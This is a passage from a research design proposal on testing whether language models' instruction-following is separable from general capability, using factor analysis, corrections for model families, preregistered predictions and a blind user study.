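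Choosing the models may be the hardest part. Strauss and Preacher show that when people are grouped in organisations, a bifactor model can appear to fit well only because the researchers ignored the grouping. The same could happen with language models from a few families. Whatever a developer generally does well would look like a general factor, and differences within each family would look like specific ones. The analysis should therefore separate differences between families from differences within them. A factor that also appears among models of the same family is less likely to reflect how much each developer invests.

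Near-copies add very little information. For samples made up of equal groups, a standard approximation is

effective number = number of models / (1 + (group size − 1) × similarity within groups).

With a similarity of 0.8, 4,000 models in 40 families of 100 give about as much information as 50 independent models. A sample of 120 models in 40 families of three gives about as much as 46, at a small fraction of the cost. That is still less than half the 100 models that Haznitrama and colleagues treat as the minimum for a valid factor analysis. With 46 independent models, a partial correlation of 0.3 has a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.55, so the study could detect a strong ability to follow instructions but might miss a weak one.

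For that reason, and because flexible factor models can fit almost any data, the main result should be a prediction that the researchers write down in advance. They would set aside all the tests of one skill, say goal inference, and predict each model's scores on them twice, first from general capability alone and then from general capability plus the format and context scores. If the second prediction is clearly more accurate, following stated constraints and using context share something with goal inference that general capability doesn't explain. The researchers would repeat this for each skill, and for tests that another team wrote after the predictions were final.

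In the last check, users would bring requests from their own work, receive replies from several models without knowing which model wrote which, and say whether they could use each reply as it stood. If 1,000 people judged eight replies each, and the study included one model from each of the 40 families, every model would get 200 judgements and a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points. The researchers could then test how well general capability predicts the share of usable replies on its own, with one instruction score added, and with separate scores for format, goals and context added. A single instruction score would be justified if it improved on general capability alone and the separate scores added nothing more. If the separate scores predicted better, and their best weights differed between groups such as programmers and people writing letters, a profile of separate scores would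 serve users better than any combined score.
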